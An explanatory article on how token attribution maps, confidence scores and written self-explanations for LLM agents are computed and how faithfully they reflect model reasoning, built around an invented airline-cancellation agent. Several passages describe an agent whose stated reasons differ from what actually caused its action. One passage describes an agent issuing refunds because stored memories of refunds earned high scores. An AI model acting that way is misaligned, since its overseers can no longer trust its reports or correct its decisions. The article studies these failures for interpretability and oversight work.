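# Token attribution, confidence scores and written explanations for LLM agents: how reliable they are as accounts of model reasoning

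## What an agent's explanations are, and what would make them faithful

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop with tools, like a search engine or a booking system, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. Companies use agents for customer service, web browsing and programming. When an agent does something that matters, people want to know why, and developers can offer three kinds of output. A token attribution map scores each piece of text for its influence on the action. A confidence score is a number that is meant to give the chance that the action is right. A written explanation is the model's own account of why it acted.

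Any of these explanations can look convincing and still misdescribe what produced the agent's action.

### From tokens to actions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Its context is the text available to it at a given moment. From the context, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

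Lecture slides from Stanford University describe generation in two steps: compute the probability of the next token from the prior context, then sample from that distribution. The program adds the chosen token to the context and repeats the procedure. Each token is therefore an output when it first appears and an input ever after, a double role that Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, treats as the root of much confusion about explanations. The probability of a whole response y₁ … y_T to a prompt x is a product:

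p(y₁ … y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

Many models write a reasoning trace before they answer. The trace becomes part of the context, like any other text, so it can affect the answer, but it may not describe what affected the answer.

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only writes text. A surrounding program detects any tool call in that text, runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the agent as producing an action a_t at step t from the history H_t = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, o_t), where each o is something the agent received (a request, a tool result, a retrieved memory) and each a is something it wrote (a thought, a tool call). The full record is the agent's trajectory.

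When an agent has a long history, the cause of an action may lie many steps back. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, define trajectory attribution as ranking everything that came before an action by how much it contributed. This includes system instructions, user messages, memories, the model's own earlier text and its exchanges with tools.

### A cancelled booking

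In an invented example, an airline runs a customer-service agent whose context opens with the airline's policy. Under the policy, customers can cancel a basic economy ticket only within 24 hours of buying it, and the agent must get the customer's explicit confirmation before it cancels anything. At 3 p.m. a customer writes that she can no longer fly on Friday and asks the agent to cancel reservation K7Q2MD. The agent calls a look-up tool, which returns a basic economy ticket bought at 9:10 that morning. The agent tells her that it can cancel the booking and asks whether to go ahead. She says yes. The agent then writes a call to the cancel_reservation tool with K7Q2MD as the argument, and the tool cancels the booking.

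Cancelling the reservation affected the customer, but looking it up did not. *SABER* (2025) makes the same distinction between agents' steps on τ-bench, a set of test tasks in which an agent with tools and a written policy serves a simulated customer. In its regressions on three models, each additional deviation in the number of state-changing actions cut the odds of success by 55 to 92 percent on airline tasks and 87 to 96 percent on retail tasks. If only one step in the trajectory gets an explanation, it should be the cancellation.

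### What the three outputs would look like

An attribution map for the cancellation might look like this, with invented scores that add up to one:

| Piece of text | Score |
|---|---|
| The 24-hour rule in the policy | 0.09 |
| The confirmation rule in the policy | 0.06 |
| The customer's request to cancel | 0.17 |
| The reservation number in that request | 0.28 |
| The purchase time in the tool result | 0.05 |
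| The agent's own question to the customer | 0.12 |
| The customer's "yes" | 0.18 |
| Everything else | 0.05 |

The reservation number makes up a good part of the tool call, and the model had to copy it from somewhere, so the place it came from will score higher in a map of the whole call. Most readers would conclude from this map that the reservation number and the "yes" drove the decision and that the purchase time hardly mattered, but they may be wrong even if every score is accurate. A map for the single token "cancel" could look quite different.

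Nguyen argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until someone specifies the output they explain, the quantity they track (such as a logit or a probability), what stays fixed, how the model generates text, and which tokens can receive a score. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The scores for "noir" concentrate on "Le chien est" if every earlier token is eligible, because those words help to predict what follows, but on "black" if only the prompt is eligible. Both results are correct, but concluding from the first that the prompt did not matter is a mistake, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. The mistake is easy to make, since in a test of one open model on 120 questions, the model's own tokens received 29 percent of the attribution and the question 25 percent.

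Methods for computing the scores include removing text, following gradients through the network and reading its attention weights (the weights with which it combines information from earlier tokens). The results tend to be described in stronger terms than the methods support. For example, Seekr's *Context attribution*, the documentation for a commercial product, describes removing sources and measuring how much the response changes, but then interprets a higher score as meaning that the model relied more on that source. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) notes that attention maps reflect only the model's internal focus, "not logic or intent".

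A confidence score computed from token probabilities describes how likely the model was to write those tokens in that context. Suppose the log shows 0.95 beside the cancellation, and the call ran to twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each. The product of those probabilities is 0.36, and their geometric mean is 0.95. Developers often make this kind of adjustment for length because, as *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (2024) notes, longer sequences otherwise tend to get lower confidence. A supervisor would probably read the 0.95 as a 95 percent chance that the agent was right to cancel, but that interpretation needs separate evidence.

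The probability a model assigns to an answer depends heavily on the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the token probabilities of the same answers after different text, using answers from five open models on four question sets. The average score was .149 when the answer followed a bare question and .732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. A confidence score can also be the model's own statement ("I am 90 percent sure") or the rate at which repeated samples agree. Researchers have to measure calibration, the match between such scores and how often the model is right, separately for each kind of score.

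"Contextual confidence score" has no settled definition, so anyone who sees the phrase in a product needs the formula to know what it measures. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* uses attention to weight the token probabilities. *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models* (2025) bases its score partly on whether a model's answers with a document agree with its answers without one. *LLM Microscope* (2025) defines a "contextual gain", Ω(Q, C) = Conf(Q, C) − Conf(Q), which is the model's stated confidence on question Q with context C minus its confidence without it. If the airline agent states a confidence of 90 with the policy and 60 without it, the gain is 30. The gain is closer to a measure of the policy's influence. It can't be the probability that the answer is right, because it is negative when the policy makes the agent less sure. Slides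 from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) add "contextual entropy", which is low when the rest of the context leaves the model few alternatives for a given token.

A written explanation is easier to read than token attributions or confidence scores. Asked why it cancelled a reservation, the agent might reply: "I cancelled reservation K7Q2MD because you bought the ticket less than 24 hours ago, which our policy allows, and you confirmed that you wanted to go ahead." The model generates this reply one token at a time, like all its output, and nothing in that process forces the stated reasons to match the computation that led to the tool call. The reply can therefore read like a record of the agent finding the rule, comparing the times and waiting for permission, whether or not the decision was made that way. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point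 about reasoning traces, which are self-reports and can diverge from the actual causes of behaviour. It proposes storing each explanation in a packet with its evidence. For an airline booking task, the packet contains the trace, the user's request, the arguments and results of every tool call, and the outcome of checks such as replaying the run.

Roth, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Systems*, also want explanations to cover the whole system, including which tools the agent used and how their results influenced it. In the airline example, if the look-up tool had returned the wrong purchase time, the agent could have followed the policy perfectly and still wrongly cancelled a ticket. An explanation that covered only the network would leave out the tool's error.

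### Four questions behind "why"

Someone who asks why an agent cancelled a booking may want to know which text is relevant to the decision, what the decision depended on, how the network computed it, or whether cancelling was right. Answering one of these questions leaves the others unanswered more often than one might expect.

A person can often tell which text is relevant to an action without examining the model. The 24-hour rule and the purchase time are relevant to a basic economy cancellation whether or not the agent used them.

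To find out what an action depended on, one has to change part of the input and see whether the action changes. For example, one can move the purchase time back three days, leave everything else the same, and check whether the probability of the cancellation call falls. If it doesn't, the action did not depend on the purchase time in that context, however relevant the time was. The probability is a better guide than a single rerun because the program samples its tokens. Reading the trajectory carefully is no substitute for this test. Chen and colleagues have assembled more than 1,300 agent runs in which annotators, with help from a language model, marked the root cause of an action. These labels are useful, informed judgements about dependence, but they don't measure it.

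Suppose the test succeeds, and the agent stops cancelling when the purchase is three days old. We still wouldn't know how the network decides. It might subtract the purchase time from the current time and compare the result with 24 hours, or it might have learned a shortcut and check only whether the purchase date is today's date. Either method would cancel the ticket bought at 9:10 this morning and refuse to cancel the one bought three days ago. But if the customer bought her ticket at ten o'clock last night, an agent using the shortcut would refuse to cancel it even though the policy allows it.

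Whether the action was right depends on the policy and the facts, and even this can be hard to determine. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench describes a cleaned set that keeps 26 of the 50 original airline tasks. Some of the discarded tasks had answer keys that required cancellations the policy forbade, so an agent that obeyed the policy would have failed them. An acceptable outcome also doesn't settle the other questions. Qian and colleagues describe a shop's agent that receives a query about a late delivery and immediately issues a refund. The customer may be delighted and the log shows no error, but the agent acted on a stored memory of refunds that had earned high scores.

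### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard terms for judging explanations are plausibility and faithfulness, which come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation can have either without the other. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led the model to its output.

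Suppose engineers rerun the customer's conversation with purchase times of three days, three weeks and three months ago, and the agent cancels the ticket every time, because a "yes" straight after its own question is enough to trigger the call. Its written explanation is then plausible but unfaithful. An auditor who checks it against the log will find nothing wrong, since the customer did buy the ticket that morning, the policy does allow the cancellation, and she did confirm. But the explanation is wrong about the cause. The purchase time made no difference to the agent's decision, so the airline will lose money the first time someone asks to cancel an old ticket. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Most people would think an attribution map was broken if it put most of its weight on a stray bracket in the tool result, yet the map could be exactly right.

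Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reasoned.

Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that people should not judge faithfulness by looking at explanations, since anyone who could do so would already understand the model and not need an explanation. Later work does not always meet this standard. To test their method, Qian and colleagues had five people mark the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and treated the sentences that all five marked as the correct answer. The markings may well be right, particularly where a malicious instruction sits in plain view in an email. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, though, agreement with them measures plausibility rather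 than faithfulness. An explanation's usefulness does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this map, even though it would reveal nothing about how the model works.

Jacovi and Goldberg find that researchers' tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions, which they set out without endorsing. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This is hard to rely on in practice, because the agent that subtracts times and the agent that matches dates agree on every booking until somebody tests a late-evening purchase. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation that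 changed when only the customer's surname changed would be suspect. The third, on which heatmaps depend, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. The airline's conversation fits this assumption poorly. A "yes" with no request before it should cancel nothing, so the request and the "yes" have a joint effect that separate scores can only divide up by some convention.

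Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will always find some input on which an explanation fails, because an explanation simplifies what it explains. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and set of inputs, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. For the airline's agent, such a claim might be that when the written explanation cites the 24-hour rule on a basic economy ticket, moving the purchase outside the 24-hour window stops the cancellation in 96 runs out of 100. An engineer could check this in an afternoon, but the result would not show whether the network subtracts times or matches dates, and it would not apply to other kinds of ticket.

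## How token attribution scores are computed

Computing an attribution map requires a number to explain and a list of pieces of text to score. The number is usually the log-probability of something the model wrote (natural logarithms here). Different methods produce similar-looking heatmaps, but their scores have different units and meanings.

### Choosing the output

The smallest output that can be explained is a single token. This is often the best choice for an agent's action, because the tool's name settles most of what the call will do and the rest of the call is largely copied from the context. To explain a longer span, such as a sentence or a whole tool call, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability of the span given the context and the preceding part of the response. The program feeds the original text back into the model and reads off the probability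 of each token, which takes one forward pass (a single run of the network over a text) and doesn't require generating the span again.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, average the log-probabilities over the ℓ tokens of the output:

S = (1/ℓ) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_ℓ | x, y₁ … y_ℓ₋₁)]

Dividing by ℓ changes the size of the scores but not their order, so it matters only for comparing spans of different lengths. Adding tokens to the target has more effect, which is why the reservation number scores so highly in a map of the airline agent's whole cancellation call.

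Many commercial models return text without probabilities. For these, Monteiro Paes and colleagues have the model write a new output for each altered input and measure how similar it is to the original output. This is a rougher guide than log-probabilities. On one set of news summaries, the rankings from five such similarity measures correlated with the log-probability ranking at 0.43 to 0.58. Text similarity is also a problem for agents, because a call that cancels K7Q2MD and a call that refunds K7Q2MD are very similar as text. Counting how often the exact action recurs over repeated runs would be safer.

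### Removing text

Leave-one-out is the simplest method. It scores a piece of text by how far the output's log-probability falls when that piece is missing:

score of piece i = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x without piece i)

To try this on the airline example, assume that the agent picks its next move by writing one token: *cancel*, *refund*, *lookup* or *reply*. With the whole history in place, the log-probability of *cancel* is −0.1, which is a probability of about 0.90. These are the invented results of removing four pieces of the history, one at a time:

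| Piece removed | Log-probability of *cancel* | Probability | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.1 | 0.90 | |
| The customer's request to cancel | −0.2 | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| The agent's question ("I can cancel this booking. Shall I go ahead?") | −0.3 | 0.74 | 0.2 |
| The customer's "yes" | −1.9 | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| The purchase time | −0.1 | 0.90 | 0.0 |

A score of 1.8 for the "yes" means that removing it would make the cancellation about six times less probable, because e^1.8 is about 6. The purchase time scores zero, but the agent may still use it. For example, the agent might cancel by default and refuse only when the date is old. Deleting the date would then change nothing, but moving it back three days would stop the cancellation.

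Removing the customer's request makes the cancellation only about a tenth less probable, even though nobody would have cancelled anything if she hadn't asked. The agent's question also mentions cancelling, so the information is still in the context, but the agent only asked that question because of the request. Leave-one-out holds everything after the removed piece fixed, so it misses any influence that passed through the agent's own later text. Cohen-Wang and Shah's group describe the same difficulty with a model that writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The birth year in the source document may get no credit for the second sentence, because the model could work out the age from the first.

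A low score can also mean that the model didn't need the text. If a model learned in training that airlines often allow free cancellation within 24 hours, deleting that rule from the policy may change its output very little, even though the rule is relevant. Removal methods look for the text that led the model to its output, which Cohen-Wang and Shah's group call contributive attribution. The group calls the search for text that supports the output corroborative attribution.

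Leave-one-out needs one forward pass for the full context and one for each piece removed, so scoring every sentence in a long trajectory can take thousands of passes. *AttriBoT* (2024) offers several shortcuts, one of which is to run the removals on a smaller proxy model instead of the model that acted. However, smaller proxies gave scores that matched the original model's less closely.

Results also depend on how a method removes text. Cohen-Wang and Shah's group delete the words, which they note can change the meaning of what remains. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco," deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the token's position and treats its content as unknown. It averages the probability of the response over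 every token that could appear there, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it given the rest of the prompt. The score is the log of the ratio of the response's actual probability to this average. For example, this method would compare a digit in the purchase time with other digits rather than with a gap in the text.

### Sharing credit with Shapley values

Removing both the request and the agent's question lowers the log-probability of *cancel* to −3.5, a probability of 0.03. So the agent needs at least one of them, but leave-one-out gives them scores of only 0.1 and 0.2, because when one is removed, the other keeps the log-probability from falling much.

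Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging over the orders in which the pieces could arrive. Take a context that lacks both pieces and add them back:

- If the request arrives first, it raises the log-probability from −3.5 to −0.3, a gain of 3.2. If it arrives second, it raises it from −0.2 to −0.1, a gain of 0.1. The average is **1.65**.
- If the agent's question arrives first, it raises the log-probability from −3.5 to −0.2, a gain of 3.3. If it arrives second, it raises it from −0.3 to −0.1, a gain of 0.2. The average is **1.75**.

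The two values add up to 3.4, the combined contribution of the two pieces. The history's mention of cancelling mattered a great deal to the decision, and the customer's request and the agent's question receive almost equal credit. The request's value of 1.65 is the average of a large effect and a tiny one, and which one applies depends on whether the agent's question is present, so no single removal lowers the log-probability by 1.65.

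For n pieces, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, give the general formula, where v(S) is the value of the output when only the pieces in S are present:

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ over all S without i of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

C(n−1, |S|) is the number of sets of size |S| that can be drawn from the other n−1 pieces, so the formula averages the gain from adding a piece within each set size and then across sizes. An exact calculation needs the value of every subset, and the number of subsets rises from 16 for four pieces to about 3 × 10²⁹ for 98 sentences.

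In practice people approximate Shapley values. Kernel SHAP, a widely used method, estimates them with a regression on random subsets, giving the most weight to subsets that are nearly full or nearly empty. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use a version that removes only a few neighbouring pieces at a time, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of pieces. This suits a news article better than an agent's history, where a request and the text that repeats it may be many steps apart. Xiao and colleagues replace the language model with a simple nearest-neighbour predictor. It finds the places in the context where the preceding text is most similar to the text before the response token, and bases its prediction on the tokens that follow those places. Computing exact Shapley values for this predictor takes little computation, but how well they explain the language model's output depends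 on how closely the predictor imitates the model.

### Fitting a model to random removals

ContextCite also removes many pieces at once, but it makes do with far fewer runs. It works as follows:

1. Split the context into d pieces, usually sentences.
2. Make a random version of the context, keeping each sentence with probability ½, and record which ones stayed.
3. Compute the probability p of the original output in that version, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)).
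4. Repeat, say 32 times, which was enough in the tests by Cohen-Wang and Shah's group.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the converted value from which sentences were present. The weight of each sentence is its score.

The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights, which sets most weights to zero. This is reasonable if the output depends on only a few sentences, as Cohen-Wang and Shah's group found in summaries and answers to questions. When few sentences matter, the method also needs few runs, because the number needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter but only with the logarithm of the total. One of their examples has 98 sentences and uses 32 runs, where leave-one-out would need 99. The same runs can be used to explain any number of statements in the response. The method does less well with single words, perhaps because an output depends on more of them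 and because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

A weight measures a sentence's effect when about half of the other sentences are missing, whereas leave-one-out measures it when all of them are present. The weights are accurate only if effects roughly add up, which the effects of redundant text do not. If we fit a linear model without a penalty to the four log-probabilities from the Shapley calculation, its weights are 1.65 and 1.75, the same as the Shapley values. But the model predicts a log-probability of about +0.7 for the full context, which is an impossible probability of 2. The conversion in step 3 prevents such predictions, but it can't make the effects of redundant pieces add up. Cohen-Wang and Shah's group suggest leaving a few random removals out of the fit and checking whether the fitted model predicts their results, which anyone who relies on the scores should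 probably do.

### Why cancel, and why cancel rather than refund?

So far the question has been "why cancel?" A person who asks it often has an alternative in mind. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, build the alternative into the target. They replace the model's output for the chosen token with the difference between its outputs for that token and for another one, the foil. The contrastive leave-one-out score is then:

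[log p(*cancel* | x) − log p(*cancel* | x without i)] − [log p(*refund* | x) − log p(*refund* | x without i)]

It makes no difference here whether one uses log-probabilities or logits. Both tokens share the same softmax denominator, so it drops out when one is subtracted from the other. Here is the airline example again, with invented figures for *refund*:

| Piece removed | Log-probability of *cancel* | Log-probability of *refund* | "Why cancel?" | "Why cancel rather than refund?" |
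|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.1 | −3.0 | | |
| The customer's request | −0.2 | −2.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| The agent's question | −0.3 | −1.7 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| The customer's "yes" | −1.9 | −4.8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| The purchase time | −0.1 | −3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With *refund* as the foil, the score for "yes" drops from the highest on the map to zero. The "yes" gave the agent permission to act, which made a cancellation and a refund each six times more probable, so it can't explain the choice between them. The agent's own question, which named cancelling, now scores highest. Both maps are correct, but an airline worried that its agent acts without permission needs the first, while the second is more useful if customers complain that they get cancellations when they wanted refunds. With *reply* as the foil, the "yes" would score highly again, because in this example most of the probability that *cancel*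 loses without the "yes" goes to *reply*.

In an example from Yin and Neubig, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary attribution map typically gives most weight to the last word, "from", which mainly determines that a verb ending in -ing comes next. When they ask why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", "dog" stands out, and when they replace "crying" with "walking" in the question, "stop" stands out.

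### Following gradients

Removal methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. Anyone with access to the model's weights can instead use gradients to score every token at once.

The network represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient of the output with respect to an embedding measures how fast the output would change if each of those numbers changed slightly. A backward pass, which works from the output back to the input, computes the gradients for all tokens together and takes about as much computation as a few forward passes at most, however many tokens there are.

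Adding up the absolute values of a token's gradient gives its gradient norm, which measures how sensitive the output is to the token but not in which direction. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding xᵢ:

score of token i = ∇ₓᵢ q(y | x) · xᵢ

Here q is the model's output for token y. The score estimates how much q would fall if the input token's embedding shrank to zero. This assumes that the slope stays constant as the embedding shrinks, which may well not hold for a large network.

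*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how gradient times input fails, using a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the method gives x no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Similarly, once the request and the question have both made an agent nearly certain to cancel, a small change to either one hardly changes the log-probability of cancelling, so both can get little credit.

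Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′, an input that is meant to carry no information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example with the flat stretch, the slope is 1 for half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the other half, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. A program approximates the integral by computing gradients at a number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5 percent, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. If the approximate scores don't add up to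 the difference, the program needs more points.

The scores divide up the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for a baseline, so their meaning depends on the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting every embedding to zero. They acknowledge that this is not a valid input to a text network, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. The straight-line path from the baseline to the input is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) explains that other paths between the same two points give scores that add up to the same total but divide it differently.

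Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on a simple problem. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number half the credit, because the output stays at zero until both numbers have changed from the baseline to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective", though they argue that integrated gradients are in some sense the natural choice. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness.

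### Using the structure of the transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks whose layers contain attention heads. At each position, a head compares a vector for the current token with a vector for each token up to and including it, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. It then uses the weights to mix information from those positions. The model computes these weights when it runs, so making a map from them takes almost no extra computation.

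A common method averages the attention weights over all heads and layers. The result shows where the heads drew information from, but not how much that information changed the output. The rest of the network may not use the information, or may use it to lower the probability of the token the model chose. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) emphasises another limitation, which is that attention is not specific to any one output. The model computes the probabilities of *cancel* and *refund* from the same position with the same attention weights, so a raw attention map can't explain why the agent chose one rather than the other.

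Heads also do different jobs, and an average treats them all alike. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, asked a model for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in a match report. When the model listed his kicks of 27, 21 and 25 yards, one head in layer 19 put high weight on those three numbers in the report, while others attended to text that had no obvious bearing on them. Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head:

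score of piece s = Σ over layers l and heads h of θ_lh × Attn_lh(s)

Attn_lh(s) is the attention that head h in layer l pays to the piece, and θ_lh is the learned coefficient for that head. Learning the coefficients involves removing random text from 2,000 examples, 32 times each, and finding the values that best predict how the output changes. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, once per model. Afterwards, scoring a new output takes less than half the time of a single forward pass. AT2 has also been used to trace answers back to a model's reasoning trace, which is closer to what an agent needs. An AT2 score predicts what removing the piece would do, based on how the model behaved on other text, without testing any removal on the case being scored.

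Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output value and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input. At each step a neuron divides its share, called relevance, among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron's total of 4 came from contributions of 3 and 1, and it has a relevance of 2, it passes back 1.5 and 0.5. In symbols, for a layer in which neuron j computes zⱼ = Σ Wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ:

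Rᵢ = Σ over j of Wⱼᵢ xᵢ × Rⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)

The small number ε prevents division by zero. The relevance scores in each layer are meant to add up to the output value, a principle called conservation.

Attention doesn't fit this rule, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. AttnLRP, the version by Achtibat and colleagues, adds rules for it. Where an attention weight multiplies a piece of information, each gets half of the relevance. Normalisation steps, which rescale the numbers in a layer, pass relevance back unchanged. At the softmax inside each head, a constant term absorbs some of the relevance, so the tokens' scores may not add up exactly to the output value. *Revisiting LRP* finds that earlier versions for transformers also lose relevance because they ignore the part of the network that encodes each token's position.

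Relevance propagation is closely related to gradient times input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, which a single backward pass can compute. The modifications are design decisions, and because of them, two networks that give the same output for every possible input can get different relevance scores. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a defect. It is one if the goal is to learn only what the output depends on, but less clearly so if the goal is to learn how a particular network reached its output. Even then, different scores do not necessarily reflect an important difference between the networks.

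Some recent methods combine several of these ideas. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, by Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), multiplies a measure of attention flow by a weighted sum of how sharply the gradient changes (a second-order term) and how far masking the token shifts the model's predictions. The second-order term can detect influence that an ordinary gradient misses where the function is flat. But the combined score has no simple unit, so a value of 0.3 is harder to interpret than it is for leave-one-out.

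### From token scores to sentence scores

Most people want to know which sentence mattered, and most methods that look inside the network score tokens (or even the separate numbers in each token's embedding, which a program then has to combine). The rule for combining them can change the ranking. Take three pieces of the airline's conversation with these invented token scores:

| Piece | Token scores | Sum | Average | Sum of absolute values |
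|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's request | 20 tokens at 0.1 each | **2.0** | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| The customer's "yes" | 2 tokens at 0.4 each | 0.8 | **0.4** | 0.8 |
| The tool result | One at +1.5, one at −1.4, 18 at 0 | 0.1 | 0.005 | **2.9** |

Different rules for combining token scores can rank different pieces of text first. Sums preserve completeness but favour long passages, while averages favour short ones. Absolute values highlight text that pulled the decision in both directions, as a recent purchase time and a restrictive ticket type might, but they hide the direction of each effect. AT2 sums attention over the tokens in a piece and averages it over the output tokens, so it favours a long policy document over a one-word reply.

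Adding up scores is riskier with removal methods. The leave-one-out scores for the request and the agent's question add up to 0.3, but removing both lowers the log-probability by 3.4. Choosing the pieces first and removing each one whole is better. Monteiro Paes and colleagues start with large units such as sentences, then divide only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and score those, which also takes fewer model runs.

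Many heatmaps rescale the scores to a fixed range or make them add up to one, which hides whether the text mattered at all. When Cohen-Wang and Shah's group asked a model which party an Australian politician had represented, the highest score for any sentence in the article provided was 0.04, presumably because the model could answer without the article. For a statement in a news summary, the highest-scoring source sentence scored 34.3. After rescaling, both sentences could appear in the same dark shade.

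The table lists what each method needs and what its raw scores mean. The number of passes is for one output.

| Method | Access needed | Model passes | What the score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Probabilities for a given output | One per piece, plus one | Fall in log-probability when only this piece is missing |
| Shapley values (exact) | Probabilities for a given output | 2ⁿ for n pieces | Average gain from adding the piece, over all orders |
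| ContextCite | Probabilities for a given output | 32 were enough in tests | Weight of the piece in a linear model of random removals |
| Gradient times input | Network weights | One forward, one backward | Estimated effect of shrinking the embedding to zero, from the slope at the real input |
| Integrated gradients | Network weights | Usually 20 to 300, forward and backward | Share of the difference between the real input's output and the baseline's |
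| Average attention | Attention weights | None beyond the original run | How much the heads drew on this position, on average |
| AT2 | Attention weights; ability to mask text during training | Less than one, after about 64,000 for training | Predicted effect of removing the piece |
| AttnLRP | Network weights and internal values | About one forward, one backward | Share of the output value that the backward rules assign to the token |

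## What mathematical results prove about attribution scores

Running the model more times can improve an estimated attribution score, but it doesn't help when the score is exact and the reader draws the wrong conclusion from it. This can happen with just two short messages.

### Two messages and one action

Suppose the airline's customer answers the agent's question in two messages, "Yes" and "Please go ahead". The agent cancels if it sees either message or both, which counts as an output of 1. If it sees neither, it doesn't cancel, and the output is 0.

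Leave-one-out gives each message 1 − 1 = 0. With Shapley values, whichever message is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets the average of 1 and 0, which is ½. A gradient needs an output that varies smoothly. Let a and b be the strengths of the two messages, from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and let the output be a + b − ab, which has the right value in all four cases. Its slope is 1 − b in a and 1 − a in b. When both messages are present, the output is saturated and both slopes are zero, so the gradient gives each message zero. Integrated gradients average the slope along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and give each message ½.

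A more cautious agent might cancel only when it can see both the 24-hour rule and the purchase time, so its output is ab. Removing either piece stops the cancellation, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, although the output rose only from 0 to 1. For a third agent, each piece adds ½ to the probability of cancelling. The table gives each piece's score for all three agents.

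| | Either piece is enough | Both pieces are needed | Each piece adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction between the pieces | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Every number in the table is correct. A leave-one-out score of 0 means the agent would have cancelled without that message, provided the other one stayed. A gradient of 0 means slightly weakening the message would change nothing. A Shapley value of ½ is the message's share of the total effect, averaged over the two orders in which the messages can be added. But for the first agent, someone who sees the zeros will probably conclude, wrongly, that the customer's consent didn't matter, and someone who sees the halves may wrongly conclude that deleting one message would halve the chance of a cancellation.

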